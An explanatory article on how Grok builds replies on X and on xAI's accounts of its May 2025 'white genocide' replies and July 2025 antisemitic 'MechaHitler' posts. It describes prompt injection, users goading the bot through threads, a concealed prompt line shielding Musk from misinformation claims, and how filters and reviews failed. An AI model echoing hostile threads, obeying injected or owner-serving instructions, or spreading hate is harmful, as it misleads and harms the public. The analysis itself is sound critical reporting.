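# xAI's explanations of Grok's antisemitic and conspiratorial posts in 2025

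## How Grok writes replies on X and what can change them

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023. xAI released it that November. People can use Grok in a mobile app, on grok.com, through a paid programming interface for businesses, and on X, the social network that Musk bought in 2022, when it was called Twitter. Grok's answers on X are public, and two sets of them caused scandals in 2025. In May, it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa under posts about unrelated subjects, and in July it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Both times xAI blamed Grok's instructions, not its training. Judging that explanation requires knowing how Grok produces a reply.

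*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), a review for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes Grok as Musk's alternative to chatbots he regarded as left-leaning. It reports that programmers under his direction worked to remove "woke ideology" from Grok's replies. At the launch, Musk also advertised Grok's sense of humor and its live access to posts on X, and he called that access "a massive advantage over other models" (Fortune, 2023). X promises "a rebellious streak" on its help page for Grok. The politics and the humor have to come from training or instructions, and live access adds strangers' posts to the text Grok writes from.

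xAI bought X in March 2025, so one group owned both the chatbot and the platform when the posts appeared. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. The company was called xAI throughout 2025, and was renamed SpaceXAI in July 2026 and SpaceX Super Intelligence that October. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* allows the names "xAI" and "SpaceXAI" to be used interchangeably.

### One reply, step by step

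X users who doubt a claim in a post can reply to it and ask the @grok reply bot. A typical question, according to Czopek, is "@grok is this accurate?", and the bot often answers in a public post of fewer than 450 characters. The bot is a different product from the Grok app, though a Grok model writes the text in both.

Before any model starts work, ordinary software assembles the text that the model will receive. xAI was referring to this software when it blamed a "code path upstream of the @grok bot" in its July apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), a radio station's news report. Part of the assembled text is the system prompt, which the operator writes and places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave, for instance how long its answers should be or which sources it should distrust. It does not appear in the thread.

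xAI keeps one set of prompts for its chat assistant and another for the reply bot. Both are in a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, where SpaceXAI's page lists the files as mostly Jinja, a template language. A template is a text with gaps and conditions, which software fills in or evaluates at each use. So the instructions that reach the model depend on the lines somebody wrote and also on the code that selects among them, and a mistake in the code can change Grok's instructions on a day when nobody has edited a line.

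The program also adds the thread to the text Grok receives. X's help page does not describe how much of a conversation the program collects, but the July apology indicates that other people's posts are almost certainly included. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre carries a report that quotes xAI as admitting that the faulty update made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts". X explains that Grok can also decide whether to search public X posts and the web before it answers, and any results are added to the rest of the text.

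The underlying model then writes the reply one small piece at a time. According to X, a language model predicts the most likely word or symbol to follow a given text. Each piece depends on the system prompt, the thread, the search results and the reply so far. Developers train their models to give the operator's instructions more weight than a stranger's post, but this learned behavior can fail. xAI concedes in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a safety report on a later model, that previous generations of Grok showed "susceptibility to hijacking via injected instructions", meaning that text from outsiders could take control of the model away from its operator. Grok 3, the model on X at the time of both scandals, belonged to those generations. Grok 4 replaced it on July 9, 2025, one day after the Hitler posts.

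Before the reply is posted, an output filter may check it. The filter is a separate program, often a small model, that blocks finished text if it falls into a forbidden category.

Finally, the reply appears under the @grok account, where anyone can quote it or tag Grok again. Grok's own words then become part of the material for its next answer, and it can also find them through search. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a statement from xAI explaining that Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet, found the viral "MechaHitler" meme and based its answer on it. xAI changed the prompts to stop this.

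### What can change the answer

Five layers shape Grok's replies on X. They differ greatly in how quickly xAI can change them and how much outsiders can inspect.

| Layer | Time needed to change it | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Months | Broad categories of data |
| Post-training | Usually days or weeks | Names of methods, but not the examples or the ratings |
| System prompt | Minutes | The text, provided xAI publishes the version in use |
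| Thread and search results | New for every reply | The thread, but not which posts or search results reached the model |
| Output filter | Hours or less | Almost nothing |

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text. In its answers to consumers' questions, xAI (2025) explains that text from the internet adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, and that the model does not look the text up again once training ends. So xAI cannot remove a bad influence from a finished model by deleting the web page it came from. The company writes that it removes some material, such as violent content, before training. It lists the training data sources for Grok 4 as public internet data, data from third parties, data from users or contractors, and data that it generated itself. X adds that it may share public posts with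 xAI for training. A new round of pretraining takes a long time to reach the public. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives a pretraining cutoff of January 2026, and the company released the model that July.

Post-training comes afterwards and uses chosen examples and ratings to shape the model's manner, values and refusals. For Grok 4, xAI lists supervised finetuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores given by people, automatic checks or another model. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) mentions examples of correct refusals. The methods had not changed much by the time of xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), which again names finetuning and reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals".

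xAI can repeat this stage without giving the model a new name. When it launched Grok 3 in February 2025 it announced that training was "ongoing, with frequent updates planned", a passage that Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* quotes (CRFM is Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models). The Grok 3 of July may therefore not have been quite the Grok 3 of May. On the evening of July 8, while xAI was deleting the antisemitic posts, the Grok account itself wrote that the company could "quickly identify and update the model", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). That sits awkwardly beside the apology a few days later, which left the model out of it.

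The system prompt is much faster to change, because an edit takes effect without retraining. In February 2025, users found that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said that an employee had pushed the change and that the company had reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. Czopek also quotes Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school that owns PolitiFact, as saying that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how such systems respond.

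xAI itself leans heavily on this layer. In the Grok 4 card, instructions in the system prompt are the company's "primary safeguard" against tendencies such as deception and political bias, and xAI claims that adding them reduces both sharply. Its test for political bias puts questions in pairs, for example whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and then the reverse, and a second model scores the difference in tone from 0 (no bias) to 1 (significant bias). The card prints a single average, 0.36, with no score for the model without the prompt, so the size of the improvement rests on xAI's word. The company published this in August 2025, six weeks after a prompt had, by its own account, led Grok to praise Hitler.

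Users can steer Grok with instructions too. In May 2025 xAI told customers of the app that they could ask Grok to be "unhinged", and warned that the result might be objectionable or offensive. So the company knew that its model could write offensive text on request. A few words of instruction were enough to produce such text, which supports xAI's view that instructions matter a great deal, but the ability to write it was already in the model's weights.

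The thread is the only layer that outsiders can change directly, by posting. It also differs for every reply, so a single offensive answer is weak evidence about the other layers. A user may have spent ten posts coaxing out that answer. Coaxing is a much less plausible explanation for a pattern of such answers across many unrelated threads.

Filters are the hardest part of this process to see from outside. Stanford CRFM quotes a draft safety framework from February 2025 in which xAI listed input and output filters among the measures it "may potentially utilize" against weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism. The filters xAI later described for Grok 4 examine requests, not replies, and cover biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material, so neither list includes hate speech. Nothing had reliably stopped hateful posts before July 8, when xAI first announced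 that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", as Bloomberg Government reported. xAI did not explain whether this was a filter or another line in the prompt.

Outsiders can check very little of this, and what they can check concerns the prompt. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. xAI got 14 points, tied for last with the image company Midjourney, and the average was about 41. xAI was among the companies that did not submit a report, so the index team collected the information itself. Stanford CRFM's item-by-item sheet for xAI, which is based mainly on documents about Grok 3, gives the company a point for publishing its system prompts but none for disclosing its training data sources, its stages of training or its post-training safety measures.

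xAI's published prompts were an incomplete record. Willison noted that xAI copied them to GitHub by hand, and that a line the company blamed in July had never appeared there. Information about Grok 4's training was also lacking at first. Nolan (2025) pointed out in the Fortune article *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the model came out without the safety document that is standard in the industry. The Grok 4 model card is dated August 20, six weeks after the release. When xAI blamed the prompt rather than the training, it was blaming the only part of its own system that outsiders could partly inspect.

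### The three claims in xAI's explanations

xAI's May and July explanations differ in their details, but in both the company claims that a change to the prompt triggered the posts, that the underlying model was not at fault, and that it did not intend the change. Each of these claims could be true while the others are false.

A prompt change is the easiest of these possible causes to investigate. Researchers can compare the dates of the posts with the history of the published prompts. They can also give the suspect lines to a Grok model through the paid interface and record what it writes, but they cannot reproduce everything that xAI's software feeds the reply bot.

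In its July apology, xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok", according to the text that KOST 103.5 reprinted. The press took this to mean that the model was not at fault. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* summarized the apology as blaming a faulty system prompt rather than the model. Read literally, xAI's sentence means only that the update changed some code and left the model's weights alone. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle whether the model was at fault, because every reply depends on both the text that goes in and the weights that process it.

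A better test is how far Grok's reply departed from its instructions. A model that raises a subject because its prompt told it to has done little more than obey. But if a prompt asks for bluntness and the model praises Hitler, the praise came from something else, possibly the thread or the model's training. Giving the same instructions to other companies' models helps separate these causes, because instructions that make every chatbot antisemitic are a different problem from instructions that do so only to Grok.

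Experiments on a model cannot show what the company intended. In May xAI attributed Grok's posts to an "unauthorized modification" by someone inside the company, and in July to an outdated instruction that had been returned to the prompt. Proof of intent would have to come from internal records of who changed what, and when. A company can also write an instruction deliberately without intending what its chatbot does with it. Without xAI's records, outsiders can only compare the instructions it disowned with the ones it deliberately wrote and published.

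## xAI's explanation of the May 2025 "white genocide" replies

### The February precedent

Less than three months before the South Africa replies, xAI had already blamed one employee for a bad line in Grok's prompt. Grok 3 came out in mid-February 2025, and within days users were sharing its answers about Musk. Some said that he and Trump deserved the death penalty, and others called him the worst spreader of misinformation on X. Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and ran its engineering, called the death penalty answers a "really terrible and bad failure", according to Nolan's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). xAI quickly added a prompt line that kept Grok from commenting on death penalty cases, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

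Somebody at xAI dealt with the misinformation answers more quietly, by adding an instruction that users later found. An X user known as Wyatt Walls posted its wording on February 23: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Latin Times reproduces the post, in which Walls places the line in the part of the prompt that handles search results. Such a rule is hard to notice from outside because Grok still answers the question but leaves out the evidence against Musk and Trump.

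Babuschkin confirmed the line the same day. He wrote that the employee responsible had thought it would help and had acted "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". In another post, quoted by VentureBeat, he said the employee had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also wrote that "Elon was not involved at any point." He took the discovery as a sign that openness worked, since users could read Grok's prompts. The Decoder objected that the prompt told Grok never to show the prompt, and Babuschkin answered that this instruction only guarded against accidental display.

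Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly questioned whether people could really change Grok's system prompt without review. The Decoder reports that reviewers missed the line before a larger update went out, which is a different failure from an employee not asking anyone, though both may have happened. From then on, xAI knew that one person could add a line protecting its owner to a public product, and that outsiders might be the first to notice.

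In April, after the line had been deleted, The Decoder asked Grok 2 and Grok 3 again who spread the most misinformation on X. Both now treated the question as inconclusive, even when it was rephrased. By xAI's account the prompt had not changed, so The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that the company may have been using other controls, such as further training. This inference rests on one outlet's tests, and the shift could also have come from something the two models shared, such as their search results. The shift may not have lasted, since AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) cites a "recent" answer in which Grok again leaned toward Musk as the biggest spreader. Still, Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for xAI to disclose its other controls too.

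### The statement, claim by claim

On Wednesday, May 14, 2025, the @grok reply bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa under posts about baseball, HBO and a kitten. The phrase refers to the claim that white people, in this case South African farmers, are being exterminated because of their race. Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025) calls such claims misleading and frequently debunked. The replies seemed to have stopped by Thursday, and many had been deleted. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Meanwhile, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and Musk's rival, posted that he was sure "a full and transparent explanation" would come soon, as CNBC Africa reported.

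xAI explained itself on X late on Thursday, May 15, American time. Sources outside the United States often give May 16, and both dates are right. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) carries the time 4:50 AM UTC on May 16, which was 9:50 on Thursday evening in California. So the explanation came at most 43 hours or so after the change that it blamed.

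xAI attributed the replies to an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt for Grok's reply bot on X, made at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14. Outside researchers had already suspected the prompt. In 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?*, the AI researcher Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta argued that a subtler change to the model's weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer than this one, which he thought "was clearly rolled out quickly and haphazardly". Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the prompt, but said a round of fine-tuning might instead have gone wrong, so that the model applied a newly learned pattern everywhere. He also raised the possibility that someone had deliberately altered the model's internals, as Anthropic had done in 2024 to make a version of its chatbot Claude that constantly mentioned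 the Golden Gate Bridge.

The bridge experiment weakens half of Guzdial's argument, since it shows that a change inside a model can also produce irrelevant answers. His point about speed is stronger. The replies stopped within hours, and restoring an old prompt is the easiest way to stop them that quickly, whereas Anthropic first had to find the part of its network that represented the bridge. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about white genocide. She told the Associated Press, in a report that Newsday (2025) carried, that chatbot answers normally vary but Grok kept making nearly identical points, and she concluded that someone had "hard-coded" them. This evidence supports xAI's account of where the fault was, but it does not rule out Riedl's alternatives.

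xAI described the content of the change in one phrase, saying that it "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The phrase names neither the topic nor the response. It also fails to explain the oddest feature of the episode, because an instruction about South Africa should matter only when somebody asks about South Africa. Golbeck assumed that whoever wrote it had made a mistake, so that the answer came up far more often than intended. The wording that Grok itself gave to users points the other way. According to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, Grok wrote that its prompt told it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and to reflect this "even if the query is unrelated". If that is accurate, the irrelevance was part of the order.

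Chatbots' accounts of their own workings are unreliable, and Grok's replies that day were contradictory. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Grok told CNBC nobody had programmed it to promote "white genocide". SiliconANGLE's *XAI's chatbot Grok just went on the fritz* (2025) includes a reply to CNN in which Grok blamed a tendency to "anchor" on a first interpretation. But a model can sometimes reproduce its system prompt correctly, and the line that users extracted from Grok in February turned out to be real. In May the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci got Grok to produce the supposed instruction behind the replies. xAI could have settled whether it was accurate by publishing the actual instruction.

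The company also wrote that somebody had "circumvented" its code review process for prompt changes. This is a more serious admission than the one in February, because someone who gets around review, unlike a reviewer who overlooks a line by mistake, has either broken a rule deliberately or had enough access that the rule didn't apply to them.

xAI's last claim, that the change violated its "internal policies and core values", is the hardest to check, since the company cited no policy. It plainly did not object to political instructions as such. Among the lines it published on GitHub that Thursday were "You are extremely skeptical" and an instruction not to defer blindly to "mainstream authority or media". So the offence must have lain in the particular response that the change demanded, or in the missing approval.

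On May 15 Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, saying that numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives". *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that xAI attributed this answer to the unauthorized change as well, but The Decoder wrote on May 19 that xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected. The Decoder thought the answer might be a side effect of the change, since the instruction Grok had recited reportedly also told it to distrust mainstream narratives. The prompt that xAI published contained a similar instruction, so an approved line could have contributed too.

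### What the promised fixes would prevent

xAI promised three things, and each bears on a different part of the failure.

xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could review and comment on every change. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*, reported that xAI would also publish a changelog. These measures would have done little against the May change. A person who can evade code review can probably evade the publishing step too, especially since xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand. Publication works better against prompt lines that the company has approved but would rather not defend in public, and it lets users compare the published prompts with what Grok recites.

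Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, was finishing an essay about the episode when xAI made the promise. She thought it could be a good step, or "transparency theater that ends quickly if it embarrasses Elon". She also wanted companies to disclose when they had adjusted a model's behavior after training in response to the news or an executive's wishes, and to keep audit trails of its outputs. xAI's promise covered only prompts, not adjustments of this kind, which The Decoder's April tests had raised questions about.

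xAI said "additional checks and measures" would ensure that employees could not modify the prompt without review. Of the three fixes, this one most directly addressed the cause xAI had named. It would also have stopped the employee who acted alone in February, if the reviewers were paying attention. It would not stop a change that the reviewers liked or their boss wanted, and it is unclear whether a rule about editing the prompt covers the software that assembles it. xAI did not describe the checks, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had put them in place.

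A team working around the clock would respond to bad answers that automated systems had not caught. The team could not prevent bad answers, but it could stop them sooner. The May change went in before dawn in California, and Grok was still bringing up South Africa in its replies that afternoon. xAI described the team as a backstop for when "all other measures fail". Platformer called it "a rare Elon Musk investment in trust and safety", if the company followed through. There was some reason to doubt that it would, because xAI had just missed its deadline for finishing the safety framework it had published as a draft in February.

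### Who made the change

xAI's statement left out the details needed to check it. The company did not name the person responsible or describe their job, publish the instruction, or explain how someone had bypassed the review. Engadget noted that xAI also did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Musk had not commented on the statement when Platformer published its column. The company's flawed February account had included a rough description of the person responsible, a motive, and an instruction that anyone could read.

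Much of the coverage attributed the change to a rogue employee. The Associated Press reported that "an employee at xAI" had made it, and *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* also blames one. In the quoted sentences of its statement, xAI wrote only that a modification "was made", without saying by whom. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* remarked that this was strange language for a company whose employee had misbehaved. xAI's promise about what "xAI employees" could do to the prompt hints that a staff member was responsible. The February episode makes that believable, as does the clumsiness of the result, which looks more like one person's rushed edit than a planned campaign.

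Others suspected that Musk was involved. He was born in South Africa and had accused some of its politicians of "actively promoting white genocide". The Trump administration had flown in a first group of white South Africans as refugees that same week. Gizmodo also noted the suggestive timing of the prompt change. On May 13 Musk shared a video of white crosses along a South African road, commenting "So many crosses". The original post claimed that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. When users asked Grok whether this was true, it replied that the crosses commemorated murdered farmers of every race. The prompt changed early the next morning. The Week's *What Elon Musk's Grok AI controversy reveals about chatbots* cites a Rolling Stone report of a similar shift. Grok at first said no evidence supported claims of a genocide against Afrikaners, the white minority to which most of the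 refugees belonged, and later became "more equivocal".

Gizmodo also addressed the joke that only Musk would be awake at 3:15 a.m. He was travelling with Trump in the Middle East, where it was early afternoon. Platformer had reported in 2023 that Musk made engineers alter X's algorithm after a post by President Joe Biden drew more views than his own. Gizmodo guessed that something similar had happened with Grok, but said it had no proof.

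The AI critic Gary Marcus warned in February that Musk would try to manipulate opinion through Grok. In May, in *Has Grok lost its mind and mind-melded with its owner?*, he wrote that Musk had "presumably continued to try", but conceded that the Grok screenshot behind his earlier warning may have been fake. A report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, concludes that humans were dictating the chatbot's response and that the subject "ties directly to Musk", without claiming that he gave the order. *Grok's 'white genocide' responses show how generative AI can be weaponized*, an article by computer scientists in The News Minute, also treats the episode as a deliberate alteration, but attributes it only to "someone".

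All of this evidence concerns motive and opportunity. It also conflicts with xAI's description of the change as "unauthorized", which would be a lie rather than just an omission if the owner had ordered it. Many of the replies called the genocide claim disputed or unsupported, a poor result for anyone who wanted to promote it, but haste could explain that result regardless of who was responsible.

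Data poisoning, in which outsiders flood X with posts on a subject until Grok absorbs them through search or training, could in principle have caused the replies, but it fits the facts badly. The idea has some surface appeal because Grok reads X and the refugees were in the news. However, search results about South Africa should not appear in an answer to a question about a baseball player's salary, and material absorbed in training would not disappear in an afternoon. xAI also had a strong incentive to blame outsiders if it could, yet it blamed a change to its own prompt.

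Gizmodo also briefly suggested that xAI workers may have seen Grok correct Musk in public and decided to change it to favor him. This explanation fits the known facts with the fewest assumptions, though it is still a guess. The change would have been unauthorized, as xAI claimed, and in line with Musk's views, as the company's critics claimed. It would also resemble the February incident, when, by Babuschkin's account, an employee shielded Musk without asking because they thought it would help. However, Babuschkin volunteered in February that Musk "was not involved at any point", and xAI gave no such assurance in its account of the May change.

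## xAI's explanation of the July 2025 antisemitic posts

On Friday, July 4, 2025, Musk announced on X that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". The following Tuesday, the @grok reply bot praised Hitler, tied Jewish surnames to hatred of white people and called itself "MechaHitler". *MechaHitler*, a video by the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says the episode ended at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, when xAI switched off the bot's text replies. For a while the bot could post only images. Over the next four days, the official explanation changed from Grok's training to the users who had provoked it, and then to a few old lines in its prompt.

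### Four days of statements

The Grok account commented first. At about 6 p.m. Eastern time on July 8, according to PolitiFact (2025), it called its earlier posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". Grok stopped replying in text shortly afterward. About an hour after its first comment, the account wrote that xAI was removing the inappropriate posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts. It added that xAI was "training only truth-seeking" and that, thanks to X's users, the company could quickly "update the model where training could be improved". Fox Business' *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, goes on antisemitic tirade* reprints this message in full and attributes it to the xAI team. The message does not mention a prompt or a code update.

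Blaze Media's *Grok issues a formal apology* interpreted the message as a promise to retrain the model. *No Grok No*, a July 9 post by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, dismissed the message with "None of this works that way." He didn't state his objections, but an obvious one is that retraining takes at least a few days, and xAI was offering it as an answer to posts that were a few hours old.

It is also hard to know whether the model or the company wrote a given statement. The Grok account mostly posts the model's own text and occasionally posts unlabeled messages from the company. On July 9 the account denied having made any antisemitic comments "yesterday or ever", which nobody at xAI would have written. So the model may well have invented the phrase about an earlier model iteration. The message about removing posts reads as if a press office wrote it, and the remark about training may be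 only a stock phrase. Still, it is the company's only statement from before xAI had settled on a cause.

"Grok was too compliant to user prompts," Musk wrote on Wednesday, July 9, in a post quoted in Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). "Too eager to please and be manipulated, essentially. That is being addressed." Engadget's *Elon Musk is trying to blame Grok's Nazi rants* read this as an attempt to shift the blame to rogue users. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* granted that Musk had a point, since the best-known answer followed a user's leading question about which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with posts celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods.

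But how readily a model complies depends largely on post-training. If Musk was right, the model itself had a weakness that a bad prompt could make worse. Musk had also suggested in June that he would retrain Grok, and Axios found it unclear how well that was going.

By July 10 he had a more technical explanation, writing on X that Grok's behavior came from "a system prompt regression that allowed people to manipulate Grok into saying crazy things". In programming, a regression is when a change breaks something that used to work. He was already making most of the points in the later apology, namely that the fault was in the prompt, that it was an accident and that outsiders had exploited it. 80,000 Hours concludes that xAI had found the cause by July 10 at the latest.

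### The apology, step by step

The long explanation appeared on the Grok account late on Friday, July 11, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Some sources date it July 12 because it was already that day in much of the world. Willison (2025) quoted the central passage and credited it to "@grok, presumably trying to explain Mecha-Hitler". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025) described the posts as apparently an official statement from xAI, and most of the press treated them that way. The posts' level of detail supports this reading, since a chatbot would not have a record of when its own software had changed.

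xAI apologized for "horrific behavior" and attributed it to an update to the code path upstream of the reply bot, which went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, July 7. The update changed how the bot interpreted users' posts by "unexpectedly incorporating a set of deprecated instructions". It was active for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day, which matches the time of the shutdown. These times make the account easier to test than Musk's remarks, because any similar post from before the update would need another cause.

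Developers call something deprecated when they have decided nobody should use it any more but have not yet removed it. By calling the old instructions deprecated, xAI in effect acknowledged that they were still somewhere in its system, where a routine update could reach them.

xAI blamed "deprecated code" in its opening post and "deprecated instructions" in the details, and these are different things. Most likely a piece of old code could still add a block of old text to the prompt, and the update set it running again. 80,000 Hours tells the story of an unnamed engineer who performs an unintended action on the live system. In the sentence the video quotes from the Grok account, however, the change itself "triggered an unintended action" that appended the instructions. Nobody in this version broke a rule. In May xAI had blamed someone who evaded review, and in July it blamed an update that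 it did not call unauthorized.

The appended block contained more than the three lines that became famous. One line told Grok that it was a "maximally based" and truth-seeking AI ("based" is internet slang, popular on the right, for saying what one thinks without caring who objects). Blaze Media notes that the block also allowed jokes when appropriate. *Grok's Meltdown* (Ticong, 2025) also lists instructions to avoid stating the obvious, to be "extremely skeptical" and to reject "mainstream authority or media". The last two closely resemble lines in the prompt that xAI published in May. This is only weak evidence for the claim that the block was old, because companies often carry lines over from one version of a prompt to the next.

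### How xAI picked out three lines

To find out which lines mattered, xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation removes one component at a time to test which one the behavior depends on. The engineers probably ran threads from July 8 through the model with the whole block in place and counted the hateful replies, then deleted one line, ran the same threads again and compared the counts. If hateful replies became rare without a certain line, that line was helping to cause them.

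The method is sound, and much better than asking Grok what went wrong. Its results are harder to interpret when lines work together. Three lines can be present or absent in eight combinations, and two lines that are harmless alone may be harmful as a pair. xAI called its three lines "operative" but did not say whether each was harmful on its own.

xAI listed the effects separately from the lines, but the wording makes most of the pairing plain.

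| Line that xAI blamed | Effect that xAI described |
|---|---|
| Speak bluntly, and do not be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct" | None that clearly belongs to this line |
| "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." | Grok reinforced leanings that users had already brought out, including hate speech in the same thread, and matched earlier posts when it should have answered responsibly or refused |
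| "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating what the post already says | Grok ignored its "core values" in some cases and gave unethical or controversial opinions to engage the user |

xAI's tests identified three lines in Grok's prompt as causes of the posts, but the company did not explain what the only political one, an instruction to offend the politically correct, contributed. It explained at some length how the other two, which concerned imitation and being engaging, could go wrong. The effects it described could occur in any bot that tries too hard to fit in, so its explanation makes the episode look less political than the prompt was.

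When xAI described the effect of the tone instruction, it put "follow the tone and context" in quotation marks, but the line it had just quoted is worded differently. xAI may have paraphrased carelessly, or the block may have contained a similar line that xAI did not list among those responsible.

### How one hostile post could spread

In xAI's account, Grok took its tone from the posts around it. In a hypothetical thread, a man posts a photo of a jammed bridge and writes that cyclists are parasites who make life miserable for people with jobs, and another user tags Grok to ask whether he has a point. With ordinary instructions, Grok might reply with some traffic figures. With the old lines in its prompt, it is instructed to reflect the tone of the post, so it writes something contemptuous about cyclists. The prompt also included an instruction not to repeat what the post said, so Grok needs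 a new insult, perhaps that there is always a cyclist nearby when things go wrong.

Then a third person in the invented thread asks what the city should do about these people. The model's input now contains the man's post and the bot's own jibe, and the most likely continuation of two sneers is another sneer, probably a worse one. Nobody has asked for hatred of cyclists. Each reply raises the level of hostility that the next one has to match, and a user who enjoys this can keep asking.

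xAI described this effect only within a single thread. 80,000 Hours suggests that it may also have spread between threads. Users shared screenshots of the most shocking replies, and if the bot searched X before answering, it could have found its own Hitler jokes and taken them as a guide to how Grok talks. The video's makers concede that outsiders don't know exactly how the bot works, so this is a guess. It is a reasonable one, because Grok 4 did something similar when it searched the web for its surname and came back with "MechaHitler".

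On July 9, *No Grok No* passed on reports that the public bot had gone wrong but the Grok people used privately had not. This fits xAI's explanation well, because the private version has its own prompt and does not reply in threads with strangers.

The mechanism is less convincing as an explanation of what Grok said. The thread that set off the Hitler replies began with a post celebrating the deaths of white children, from an account that trolls had created under the Jewish-sounding name Cindy Steinberg. Grok attacked the supposed author with equal venom and singled out her surname, rather than echoing the post. An instruction to reflect tone can explain the venom, but the suspicion of Jewish surnames and the choice of Hitler must have come from other text the bot was reading or from its training. Outsiders cannot always tell which, because, as *No Grok No* warns, users can hide invisible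 instructions in their posts, and screenshots do not show them.

### "Independent of the underlying language model"

xAI's claim is probably correct as a description of the code update, but the ablations cannot support any broader interpretation. They changed the prompt but not the model, so they can show which lines made this model write hateful replies. To learn whether a different model would have written them with the same lines, xAI would have had to test one.

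The company also did not say which model was answering on July 8, though Grok 3 was the announced one. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* reports that the X user Wyatt Walls, who had posted the wording of the February instruction, suspected xAI of quietly putting Grok 4 behind the bot before its launch. Walls pointed to a reply about Jeffrey Epstein that the bot wrote as if it were Musk, and to Grok 4's tendency to look up Musk's opinions before giving its own. This evidence is suggestive at best, and a bot can confuse who is speaking for many reasons. But if Walls was right, the model changed within days of the prompt change, and it would be much harder to call the fault independent of the model.

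The word "deprecated" normally implies that the instructions were once in use. If these lines had run on the public bot before, they did not cause a scandal of this kind then, so something else must have changed by July, perhaps another part of the prompt, the model, or the number of trolls who had noticed. But the lines may never have been live. 80,000 Hours describes them as a shelved version that the public was never meant to see. xAI could have settled this by saying when, if ever, the lines were in use.

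### What xAI fixed

xAI said that it had removed the deprecated code and "refactored the entire system to prevent further abuse", in the version of the apology that The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025) reprints. Removing the code is the obvious repair and should stop those particular lines from coming back. Refactoring is vaguer. The word usually means tidying up the structure of a program without changing what it does, so it tells outsiders that engineers worked on the system and little about the result. And "abuse" keeps some of Musk's earlier emphasis on users. In the same post xAI thanked X users for helping to identify "the abuse of @grok functionality", as though the trouble had been what people did with the bot.

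xAI also promised to publish the bot's new system prompt on GitHub, and did so. The Decoder quotes several of the lines. Grok should assume that subjective viewpoints from the media and from X users are biased, and should look for sources that represent all sides when it has to search on a controversial question. It should avoid engaging directly with users who seem to be manipulating or provoking it. If a political question tries to force "a certain format or partisan response", it may ignore the restriction. A request to name the one historical figure who would best deal with some hated group is close to that description, so these lines do address the trick that worked on July 8. They also reverse the old instructions, because the bot now has a reason to distrust the posts it had been told to imitate. A line that invited "politically incorrect" claims stayed in, on condition that evidence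 supports them.

But all of these are instructions, which work only if the model follows them. Within hours of the bot's return, Musk wrote that xAI had given up on fixing the problem with a better system prompt, which turned attention back to the foundation model. If the ban on hate speech that xAI announced on July 8 was a filter, it would be a stronger protection, because a filter catches hateful text whatever caused it.

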